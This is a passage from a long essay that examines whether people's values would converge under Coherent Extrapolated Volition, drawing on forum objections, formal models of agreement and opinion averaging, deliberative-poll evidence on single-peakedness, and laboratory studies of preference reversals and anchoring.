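| The process does not implant the answer | Agreement comes from the people and not from d | Always | None of the three measures detects it reliably |

The first three are open questions, and the proposal can survive a good deal of failure on them. Yudkowsky says that different possible futures of the same Fred would probably write different AIs, so he never assumed that routes don't matter. He also didn't assume that d has a single right value. He thought that different satisfactory definitions might lead to different stable results, and he accepted that as long as people ended up in what he called a "Nice Place to Live".

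CEV can also work with some uncertainty about individuals, because groups are often easier to predict. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. If each person independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, the share of n people who agreed would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), and about 2,700 people would be enough for that precision. But a larger group only averages out independent errors, so it doesn't help if the AI's model of human reflection is wrong in the same way for everybody.

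This also makes the fourth assumption the hardest to check. A procedure that used persuasion to bring everyone to the same opinion would produce little spread, little muddle and strong agreement. Distance gives some protection when the steps are visibly weak. But an answer counts as close if the person would readily accept the explanation, and a skilled persuader could get her to accept it.

### Different experiences and different values

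Trott's *Alignment*, a LessWrong post, proposes something much like CEV for one person, and a long comment under it collects objections to the idea. Several concern the path a person's views take during extrapolation. Marcello, another commenter on the forum, had pointed out that someone's mood when she hears an argument may affect whether she trusts it. Since the arguments she trusts affect which ones she accepts next, a small difference at the start could become a large one.

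Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, raised a related problem with a plan to learn a person's values by watching her in many virtual environments with fake memories. He suggested that giving her different life experiences may make her a different person with different values. Rohin Shah, who had written in favour of studying such methods, agreed that anyone who accepts this should give up on finding "the true human utility function", a single consistent scale of everything a person values.

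Replies to the comment accept that human values are path dependent but still defend something like CEV. According to one, people would love many possible worlds compared with the present one, so an AI could pick any of them and do very well. Another suggests stopping the extrapolation early, because someone twice as clever who thinks for ten times as long with ten times as much information might move in a fairly consistent direction, even if unlimited reflection has no single end point. It compares this to a valley that seems from far away to have one lowest point but turns out to have many small hollows.

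Stopping early fits Yudkowsky's guess that people would want CEV only to give civilisation "emergency first aid", without trying to find the best possible future. The other reply needs a standard for calling all those worlds good. If the standard is what people would want after reflection, different routes of reflection may give different verdicts. If it is what people want now, their present preferences settle the question that extrapolation was supposed to settle. This problem hardly matters for famine or human extinction, where the verdicts would probably agree. It matters more for questions on which people have few settled views, such as whether to create new kinds of minds.

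### Separating values from mistakes

In a comment on the LessWrong essay that crazy88 co-wrote, Yudkowsky explains how "knowing more" might work. The AI builds a model of how a person makes decisions and separates what she ultimately values from what she believes. It then replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the model again. Someone about to drink a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water would then ask for water. Yudkowsky admits that human decision-making is too messy for such a simple substitution.

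Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that nobody can infer a person's preferences from her actions without assuming something about how rational she is. A woman who buys a lottery ticket every week might want the money and overestimate her chances, or she might know the odds and enjoy a week of hoping. Her purchases fit both explanations, but if we corrected her beliefs, she would stop buying tickets in the first case and carry on in the second.

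More data about her behaviour might not solve this. According to the comment under Trott's *Alignment*, Paul Christiano considered an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. He still thought it extremely hard to get from the table to a reasonable account of what the person wants.

A defender can reply that the AI would have more evidence than behaviour, since Yudkowsky allows it a complete readout of the brain. That might show whether the woman enjoys hoping or miscalculates. This helps if the brain keeps beliefs and values reasonably separate, which Armstrong and Wei Dai both doubted. Charlie Steiner, another writer on the forum, added that the AI would need a theory to get any values out of a brain. For example, the AI would have to decide which atoms count as part of the person, and what to do if she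 says different things at different times.

Fred's case avoids much of this difficulty because he already wants to be free of hatred, so the AI can favor that wish over his plan to kill Steve. Suppose another man hates Steve just as much but regards his own reluctance to kill as cowardice. The AI could describe this conflict accurately and still have to choose which side represents his volition, and knowing more about his brain may not be enough to decide.

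### What the process might add

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that a person can't forever aim to approximate the self she would become under ideal conditions, because she also has to decide what kind of person to be. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A simple robot might have its goal written in one place, so we could make the robot more intelligent and check that its goal had stayed the same.
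2. People have no such place. Their beliefs, feelings and habits are tangled together, and on the view that Carlsmith criticises, a person's true values are whatever the right idealisation produces.
3. We therefore can't reject an idealisation because it changed her true values, and there is no independent truth about value for it to miss.
4. We still have to exclude some procedures, such as hitting her on the head.
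5. If we choose by her present attitudes, we rely on attitudes that we meant to correct. If we choose by her idealised attitudes, we need to know already which idealisation to use.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with complex patterns of light and can't explain why to the ordinary Carlsmith. He insists that creating a field of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. CEV has a fairly good answer to this case. Because galaxy Joe can't explain his wish, it is at what CEV calls long distance, so the AI should give it little weight as an instruction, though it might still treat it as a warning.

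Another of his cases is harder for CEV. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist would be dismayed to learn that it would change her too, but after reading it she would think she had seen something important. The change might be at short distance, since she could agree after a single explanation. The difficulty is whether the AI should include the novel when it works out what she would want if she knew more.

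Carlsmith considers a test he discussed with Carl Shulman, which is to distrust any influence that would work regardless of its content. An orator who can convince people of anything fails this test. The novel passes because it works through what it says. People's love for their home town seems to fail, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, but few of us would call that brainwashing.

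Yudkowsky gives a partial answer in another comment on the essay that crazy88 co-wrote. He says that if he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want that future desire to count in favour of giving it to him. He would rather use his present values to judge which new desires are worth acquiring. The altruist could exclude the novel on the same grounds. But a slaveholder could then exclude a novel that would turn him against slavery, and Yudkowsky wanted CEV to include that kind of moral growth.

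Other critics doubt that we know what the AI should extrapolate. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the whole world and a better planning system would clean more floors, but it would never ask whether cleaning floors was worthwhile. Defenders can answer that people do question their aims, and CEV relies on that. We still need to know which features of a person make this possible and whether a particular model of her includes them. A table of which words follow which in someone's tweets clearly leaves them out, but nobody has a test for when a more detailed model is good enough. It is also not obvious why an AI should act on a wiser person's desires rather than, for instance, her dreams.

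In another thought experiment, the extrapolated people agree because of how researchers built their simulated world. Suppose AI researchers believe in astrology and adjust their simulation until the planets govern people's lives. They then model people living there for thousands of years. The simulated people come to believe in astrology with good reason, since it is true in their world, and the researchers see nothing wrong with the result because they believe in it too.

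Arbital suggests that an AI which understands what its instructors mean could first learn what they intend by terms such as "know more". This would help if the instructors had a clear idea of how people become wiser but had expressed it badly. If they had no clear idea, the AI couldn't recover one from their instructions. Yudkowsky advised against trusting any part of the system until it had been shown to work better than its makers, but he did not explain how to show this for moral reflection.

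### Whether reflection brings people together

Yudkowsky gives two main reasons to expect some overlap. Many disagreements come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have, and the extrapolation should reduce all of these. He also thinks hatreds cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis pull in opposite directions, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone. This second argument depends on people hating different groups. If most of the world hated the same small minority, that hatred would add up too.

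Armstrong worried in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes," because the wish to become better people leads to abstract ideals, on which people differ far more than they do in everyday life. A reply proposes first finding what humanity wants together and then extrapolating that. This would guarantee a common starting point, but it would also build in whatever mistakes most people share.

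People's circumstances affect their aims as well as their beliefs. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, could end up empty. An AI could give the hunter everything the computer scientist knows, and he might then share some of her interests, but it is less clear that this would reveal what he had wanted all along.

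In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the fullest recent treatment of the question, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They think this is unlikely, and they don't take present agreement as strong evidence for it.

People agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. With more advanced technology, people could pursue their ultimate aims much further, and those aims may conflict. For example, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying preferences both want better medicine today. Eventually the first might aim for uniform bliss with few preferences left to satisfy, which the second would consider a poor life.

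Some present agreement also comes from social pressure. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which ended its support for polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Industrial economies, the results of wars and the demands of trade may likewise have done a lot to spread liberal values. Past moral progress also depended on mistreated groups campaigning for themselves. Chickens can't campaign for themselves, and people might design digital minds that never complain.

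Forethought's most general argument is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres must still be close together, but that is little evidence of where they will be after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back together. Shared facts and good arguments might bring people's views closer, and Forethought accepts that AI advisers could remove many factual and logical errors. It still expects people with different starting points and different methods of reflection to reach different conclusions.

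These arguments rely on analogy and history, since nobody has watched people reflect with the help of such advisers. They also concern a much stronger convergence than CEV needs. People could agree that an AI should prevent extinction without agreeing on an accurate theory of the good. However, Forethought also holds that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If that is right, an AI that acted only on broad agreement could prevent disasters and still leave us far short of the best futures.

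### Acting on partial agreement

The strongest case for CEV is that people can benefit from help even when they disagree or contradict themselves. Arbital imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these preferences, but it would be absurd to let him go hungry for that reason. A friend can still offer him all three at once, or let him choose and make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. Similarly, someone fetching a single kind of juice for two people can look for one they both like.

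Acting on present preferences also has serious faults. People sometimes ask for things that would harm them because they don't know the facts. Arbital adds that if the ancient Greeks had built a powerful AI with their own values, they might have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Present preferences are also path dependent, since they reflect an upbringing that could have gone differently. Their main advantage is that people can change them later, but this doesn't help if an AI has already acted irreversibly on the earlier ones. CEV's rule of leaving options open is meant to preserve that freedom, but it works only if the AI recognises which questions are still unsettled.

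Where wishes conflict, people could also make deals. Forethought thinks the most likely way to reach a very good future is partial convergence combined with trade. Arbital suggests a parliament in which people can use their limited influence on what matters most to them. A minority that cares strongly about animals could then protect them, as long as most other people gain little from hurting them.

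Such deals depend on who takes part and what happens if they fail. Arbital proposes giving everyone now alive an equal say, as a simple rule most people could accept. A reader commenting on the page objects that others could demand weight for past generations or for people's current influence. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

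The fallback can matter even more. In the parliament's original version, each member has an equal chance of becoming dictator if there is no agreement. A note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital page in 2023 accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to this rule. Suppose that 1% of people genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else, which would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If a good future is worth 1 to each of the others, their expected value from the fallback is

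0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

Since this is below zero, the other 99% would do better to accept a future worth nothing to them than to take their chances. The 1% could therefore demand control of all the resources in exchange for not creating the hell. They could not make this threat if the fallback were for the AI to shut down. Everybody's extrapolated wishes are the same in both cases, and the programmers have to choose the first fallback rule before they can consult those wishes.

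## Formal models of discussion and agreement

Forethought's two walkers end up far apart because nothing pulls them back together. In mathematical models of discussion, people might converge by learning from what others believe, giving weight to others' opinions, or coming to see a dispute in the same terms. The models' assumptions are stated exactly, so we can check how much each result depends on them.

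### Agreement about facts

The best-known result is a theorem that Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree*. It concerns two people's *posteriors*, the probabilities they give to some event after receiving their private information. Their *priors* are the probabilities they had before. Something is *common knowledge* if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. If two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. The proof is short:

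1. Let P be the most specific fact that is common knowledge between them.
2. P covers several situations that the first person could tell apart. Her posterior must be the same number, q₁, in all of them, or it wouldn't be common knowledge.
3. The probability of the event given P is an average over those situations, so it is also q₁.
4. By the same reasoning it equals the second person's posterior, q₂.
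5. They share a prior, so there is only one probability of the event given P, and q₁ = q₂.

Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann's abstract example of this can be restated with four numbered balls. Someone draws one at random, and Ruth and Omar each estimate the chance that it is ball 1 or ball 4. Ruth learns only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Omar learns only whether it is 4. Both know what kind of information the other gets. The ball is number 1, so Ruth's estimate is 1/2 and Omar's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's.

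Each can work out the other's answer in advance, but they still disagree. As far as Omar knows, the ball might be number 3, and in that case Ruth couldn't tell whether his answer was 1/3 or 1.

Ruth and Omar can solve this problem by talking. When Omar announces 1/3, they both know that the other has ruled out number 4. Ruth already knew that the ball was low, so she repeats her estimate of 1/2. Omar can now rule out number 3, because if it were the ball, Ruth would have known only that it was high until his announcement ruled out number 4, and she would now say 0. That leaves 1 and 2, so he changes his estimate to 1/2.

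*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that two people who take turns stating their probability for an event, each updating on the other's answer, always end up agreeing if they share a prior and each can distinguish only a finite number of situations. For any number of steps, the paper constructs a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting answers until the last step and then agree.

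The two may also agree on a worse answer than they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Suppose Ruth and Omar each see how a different fair coin landed, and they estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say 1/2, although they would know the answer if they shared what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare. If Omar's coin landed heads 51% of the time, Ruth would say 51% after seeing heads and 49% after seeing tails, so her answer would reveal how her coin landed.

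These results are difficult to test by listening to people talk. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, proved that any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation, as long as one person agrees at once whenever the other claims to be certain. In one of their examples, two people both say 1/4 twice and then both switch to 3/4. A transcript in which nobody changes their mind therefore doesn't prove that people are reasoning well or badly, because the theorem lets us invent private information that would make what they said rational.

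The agreement results depend heavily on the assumption of a common prior. Harsanyi defended it, arguing that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was less sure, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities. This might count against the assumption, or it might be because they suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. He also thought that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not if their priors differ from the start.

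None of this shows that people's aims converge. Two people can agree that a bypass has a 30% chance of closing the shops on the high street and still differ on whether they want it. Applying the theorem to a moral claim, such as "the bypass would be unjust", would require assuming that everyone has the same prior about justice, which is close to assuming the convergence that Smith wanted to establish. For CEV, these theorems could show at most that people who knew everything the AI knows would have the same beliefs.

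### Averaging opinions

The statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model assumes much less sophisticated reasoning. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe it as a process in which everybody repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's, using weights that never change. The opinions can be estimates of a fact or positions on a scale from 0 to 10, so the model also applies to preferences.

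Suppose A starts at 2 and B at 8. A gives her own opinion a weight of 0.8 and B's 0.2, while B gives his own 0.6 and A's 0.4. After one round, A is at 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, and B is at 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6. The last two columns of the table swap the weights, so A gives B's opinion 0.4 and B gives A's 0.2.

| Round | A | B | A, weights exchanged | B, weights exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
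| Start | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 3.68 | 4.64 | 5.36 | 6.32 |
| 3 | 3.87 | 4.26 | 5.74 | 6.13 |
| Eventually | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

To find the end point without going through the rounds, let a be the weight A gives B and b the weight B gives A. The sum bA + aB stays the same in every round, so the consensus must be

(b × A's start + a × B's start) / (a + b).

The first set of weights gives (0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 8) / 0.6 = 4, and the second gives (0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 8) / 0.6 = 6.

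In both cases the gap between A and B shrinks by 60% every round and the disagreement disappears. The starting opinions and the evidence are also the same, yet the consensus differs by 2 points on a 10-point scale. Whether that is a problem depends on where the weights come from. A might defer to B for the good reason that he is a traffic engineer and the question is about traffic. She might also defer to him because the moderator introduced him as "Professor" and her by her first name. The model gives the same result either way, so we cannot tell from a consensus reached by averaging whether someone manipulated it.

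In larger groups, a person's influence on the consensus depends on how much weight she gets from people who are themselves influential. Jackson and Golub (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, ask when such averaging leads people to the truth if everyone starts with an independent, imperfect estimate of some true value. They prove that everybody in a large society reaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks towards zero as the society grows. If a well-known commentator keeps a fifth of the influence however many people join, a fifth of her initial error remains in the final answer. They also show that whether people reach the truth is unrelated to how fast they reach consensus, so quick agreement in a small group is poor evidence that the group is right. Preferences may not have a true value for the average to approach.

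Averaging also ignores why people hold their opinions. Suppose two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each tosses it once and gets heads. Each should then put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. When they share their results, they have seen two heads in two tosses, so both should move to 3/4. In DeGroot's model, they would stay at 2/3 because they already agree. Averaging can never take anyone beyond the most extreme opinion in the group, but combining evidence can. A group that becomes more extreme after a discussion may therefore have learned something rather than just conformed.

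### Lasting disagreement

In DeGroot's model, people forget where they started, apart from what survives in the current opinions. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, add a lasting influence from the conditions that produced each person's first opinion. In a simple version of their model, a person's new opinion is

α × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − α) × (her starting opinion),

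where α is between 0 and 1. The lower it is, the more stubborn people are. As α approaches 1, the final opinions approach those in DeGroot's model.

Take the first set of weights again and let α be 0.5. The two people stop moving when

A = 0.5(0.8A + 0.2B) + 0.5 × 2
B = 0.5(0.4A + 0.6B) + 0.5 × 8.

The solution is A = 2.75 and B = 6.5. The gap between them has narrowed from 6 points to 3.75, and further rounds of discussion won't change it. Friedkin and Johnsen argue that sociologists don't need separate theories for conformity and conflict, because the same process can produce both.

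If we exchange the weights, A ends at 3.5 and B at 7.25. The exchange shifts each final opinion by 0.75, compared with 2 when nobody was stubborn. So attachment to a starting opinion prevents consensus, but it also reduces the influence of whoever can change the weights. A group that fails to agree is therefore not necessarily easier to manipulate than one that agrees.

The two models also make different predictions about whether changes of opinion last. Suppose A goes home after the discussion and consults only herself. In DeGroot's model, she stays at the consensus. In Friedkin and Johnsen's, she loses half of her remaining change in every round, going from 2.75 to 2.375 and eventually back to 2. That prediction assumes that the discussion didn't affect the reason for her initial opinion. This holds if she opposed the bypass because she lives beside the route, but if she opposed it because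 of a false rumour about the cost, learning the truth could permanently change her starting point.

*Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017) relaxes the assumption that patterns of influence are fixed, which is more realistic because people often decide during a discussion whom to trust. Real opinions are also less orderly than averaging suggests. According to Goyal and colleagues, many of these models fail to explain the opinion mixing in their online polls.

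### Agreeing what the dispute is about

People can also reach a sensible collective decision without converging at all. Suppose three people are choosing between no library, a small one and a large one, and their preferences are as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | None | Small | Large |
| Mara | Small | Large | None |
| Tess | Large | None | Small |

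Ivo and Tess prefer no library to a small one, Ivo and Mara prefer a small one to a large one, and Mara and Tess prefer a large one to none. This is a *majority cycle*, in which each option loses to another. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third option wins. She can therefore get any result she likes by choosing which option to hold back, without discussing libraries at all.

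Suppose Tess changes her ranking to large, small, none. The small library now beats both of the others, whatever the order of the votes. An option that no other option beats in this way is a *Condorcet winner*. The three people still have different favourites, but their preferences now fit on a line from no library to a large one. They are *single-peaked*, which means that the options can be put in a single order on which everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the person in the middle can't lose. As long as everyone's preferences fit on the line, voters also have no reason to misreport them.

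List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, explain how discussion might produce single-peaked preferences. People first agree on a dimension, then place the options on it in the same order, and finally rank the options by their distance from a favourite. In a discussion of electricity, for instance, participants may come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and pollution, with coal at one end, natural gas in the middle and wind power at the other. They might still disagree about which to build. List and colleagues call this shared view of the dispute *meta-agreement*.

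### The test on deliberative polls

List and colleagues looked for this effect in nine deliberative polls, covering 13 issues. Participants ranked between three and five options before and after deliberation. Large groups are almost never perfectly single-peaked, so the researchers used a measure of how close they came:

S = m/n.

Here n is the number of participants, and m is the largest number of them whose rankings all fit one ordering of the options. In the library example, S is 2/3 at first and 1 after Tess changes her mind.

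On average, S rose by 0.101, so about ten more people in every hundred fitted the best available ordering. The size of the change depended on how much public attention the issue had already received.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Mean change in S | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Texas electricity policies, New Haven revenue sharing | 7 | +0.141 | +0.051 to +0.288 |
| Moderate: broader goals for Texas electricity | 3 | +0.116 | +0.087 to +0.135 |
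| High: New Haven airport, Australian head of state, British monarchy | 3 | −0.006 | −0.052 to +0.038 |

The high-attention issues had only three options each. With three options and no ties, S can't fall below 2/3, so it had less room to improve on these issues. List and colleagues made a rough adjustment for this, and the pattern remained.

The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. The four options were full local control, voluntary agreements, state incentives and state requirements. These have an obvious order, from no compulsion to full compulsion, so the questionnaire had already largely supplied a dimension.

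Participants were finding a common way to see the dispute, but they did not generally come to agree on a favourite. An index of agreement on first choices rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average.

S rose more among participants who knew more at the end (0.147) than among the others (0.052). List and colleagues take this as evidence that learning was partly responsible, and that people weren't just copying the rankings of politicians they liked. However, participants weren't randomly assigned to learn more, and those who ended up well informed may have differed in other ways.

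*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, provides stronger evidence from the New Haven poll. Eight small groups were randomly assigned to discuss revenue sharing first and the airport second, and another eight to do the reverse. All 132 participants answered the questions before the event, between the first two sessions and at the end. On revenue sharing, S rose by 0.21 in the groups that had just discussed it and by 0.07 in the others. When the other groups then discussed it, S rose by 0.21 in those groups and fell by 0.02 in the groups that had discussed it first.

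The discussions made little difference on the airport issue, where S was already 0.77 at the start. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year and seven on revenue sharing. So the effect of the discussions on revenue sharing seems real, though the experiment covers only two issues in one city.

Two details in List and colleagues' figures make the overall result less impressive. First, all 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before deliberation, so although deliberation may have made cycles less likely, it didn't eliminate any. Second, it changed the winner on eight issues. In one of the Texas polls, for example, conservation replaced new wind or solar plants as the winner.

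Second, tied rankings can count as failures to be single-peaked. In another Texas poll, researchers could count a first choice for only 156 of 230 participants before deliberation, compared with 225 afterwards. Some of the rise in S there may come from people breaking ties between options without changing how they saw the dispute. This can't explain much of the New Haven result, because most people there had a first choice from the start.

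### Objections from other models

Rad and Roy, in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021), argue that when people can be indifferent between options, we should look for *single-plateaued* preferences, which allow someone to have several neighbouring favourites. In their computer simulations, rational deliberation tended to bring groups closer to this pattern. But when the simulated people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, deliberation tended to create majority cycles where there had been none, whether or not the group reached meta-agreement.

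In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, stubbornness limits the power of whoever controls how much weight members give each other's opinions. In Rad and Roy's model, it can produce majority cycles, which give power to whoever controls the order of voting. An organiser therefore can't assume that firm opinions protect a group from manipulation, because their effect depends on whether the group averages its positions or votes on them.

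*On the Elusive Notion of Meta-Agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2013) objects to the explanation itself, arguing that meta-agreement is a very demanding condition once its requirements are spelled out, and that it leaves little room for pluralism. Tess's first ranking shows why this might be a problem. She preferred no library to a small one, perhaps because she thought a small one would soon close for lack of books. That view is sensible, but it doesn't fit on a line from no library to a large one. Another resident might care only about whether the building would cover a cemetery. If the group treats size as the only question, it avoids the cycle by dropping considerations that some members had good reasons to raise.

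A defender can reply that S only measures how well people's rankings fit together, which doesn't require people to think about a dispute in the same way. List and colleagues accept that people can become more single-peaked without meta-agreement, for instance by copying the rankings of politicians they identify with. This makes the condition easier to satisfy, but it also makes a rise in S weaker evidence of good deliberation. A one-sided booklet that presented an electricity plan purely as a matter of cost could also raise S.

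Chung and Duggan's *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation* (2020) compares three ways a group might argue towards a joint position. *Myopic discussion* has no determinate long-run outcome. *Constructive discussion* reaches a conclusion, but the conclusion can depend on the group's starting position. In their model, only *debate* leads to the same compromise from every starting point. In theory, then, only some procedures are path-dependent. Deliberative polls don't correspond exactly to any of the three, because participants never have to settle on a joint position, so experiments are needed to find out whether their answers depend on the path the discussion takes.

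## Laboratory tests of reflection and framing

Researchers can test for path dependence in a laboratory by varying one thing that should not affect people's answers, such as the order of the questions or a random number. They can also let people practise, pay them for careful answers or make them stop and think, to see whether the effect goes away.

The economist Charles Plott set out the *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to Sugden's *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Plott held that everyone has coherent preferences but that biases can influence what people do in unfamiliar tasks. On this account, people with enough incentive and experience arrive at considered choices that reflect what they wanted all along.

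On the rival view, people often construct a preference when asked for it. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* applies this to important, complex or unfamiliar choices, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. People have no master list of answers to consult, so they might start from a convenient number and adjust it, or pick the option that does best on the feature they care about most. Different questions encourage different methods, and so can produce different preferences.

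Deliberation could help people find out what they already want if Plott is right, but if Slovic is right, whoever designs the questions helps create the answer. Slovic and two colleagues therefore proposed that survey designers should see themselves as architects building a defensible answer rather than archaeologists uncovering an existing one.

### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of the best-known tests on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers pairs of bets like this one, in which each chip was worth 25 cents:

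| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips | 1/12 chance of losing 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips | 10/12 chance of losing 5 chips | 9 chips |

Participants first chose between the bets and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the long shot. Ranking two options one way when choosing and the other way when setting prices is called a *preference reversal*.

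This pattern can cost people money. Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet but prices it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12, and is willing to trade at those prices. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 12 chips, exchange it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and buy that back for 8. She ends up with no bet and 4 fewer chips. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people stuck to their answers even though they kept losing money.

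In 1979 Plott and David Grether published experiments designed to discredit this work. They listed thirteen reasons it might be irrelevant to economics, including that people might behave oddly because psychologists were running the study. They added special incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but to their surprise the reversals remained.

Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman later studied the causes of reversals by looking at cases in which a cash sum fell between a person's prices for the two bets, and checking whether she preferred the cash to each bet. Someone who prices the long shot at 12 chips but would rather have 10 chips in cash has overpriced it. Such overpricing accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. A likely reason is that prices and prizes are both amounts of money, so people start from the prize and don't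 adjust enough for the poor odds. In a related study, reversals fell from 41% to 24% with non-cash prizes such as a week's cinema pass.

How a question is asked also matters for public policy. Slovic describes a choice between two road-safety programmes in which 67% of respondents chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of these answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. A citizens' panel that ranks projects could therefore reach a different result from one that puts a value on each.

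Two later teams removed reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Plott's hypothesis predicts this, but so does the simpler idea that people learn to avoid penalties. The woman in the example could protect her money by raising her price for the safer bet, lowering her price for the long shot or choosing the long shot, so her later consistency doesn't show which of her original answers was right, or whether any was. Sugden and his colleagues also tested Plott's hypothesis in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and found that people often kept violating the standard theory of choice under risk even after repeated, paid practice.

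### Arbitrary starting points and orderly answers

People can also give answers that are consistent with one another but all depend on an arbitrary first answer. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then gave the most they would pay for each, knowing they might have to buy something.

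Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball, and the better of two wines more than the other. They seemed to know which product they preferred but not how much it was worth to them.

Perhaps the students just didn't know enough about keyboards. In the next experiments, people therefore heard an unpleasant noise over headphones before they said how much money they would want to hear it again. In one of these, 90 students first considered a hypothetical payment of between $0.41 and $9.97, which came from their social security numbers. Those with higher numbers went on to ask for $5.76 on average, and those with lower numbers for $3.55. The order of the noises varied too. Some students priced the shortest noise first and worked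 up, while others started with the longest and worked down. Their average prices were:

| Length of noise | Shortest first | Longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, so each seemed to know what its comfort was worth. But the group that began with the shortest noise asked for $1.77 to $1.99 more than the other group at every length. Ariely and colleagues explain that people set their first price near the number they had just considered, whatever the length of the first noise, and then adjusted later prices from there.

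The first answer then acts as a precedent. Suppose a woman agrees, more or less at random, to pay $25 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If someone offers her a better bottle for $25, she will accept, and from then on she will price good wine above $25. Her answers are consistent, and she may repeat them for years. But if she had refused the first bottle, she could have been equally consistent at lower prices. So a person's answers can pass tests of repeatability and persistence and still be path dependent.

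Learning what other people would accept did not help either. In another experiment, groups of six to eight students bid against each other to be paid to hear the noise, and saw everyone's bids on a board. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of $1. Over nine rounds the bids within each group moved closer together, but toward a price that depended on the amount the experimenters had first asked them to consider. The average payment was 59 cents per noise in the groups that started from $1 and 8 cents in the others.

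The first number had more influence than later ones. In another experiment, 44 students priced three different noises after considering 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three numbers, but those who started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while those who started with 90 asked for 63. If the students had treated the numbers as equally good information about the noises, the order should not have mattered.

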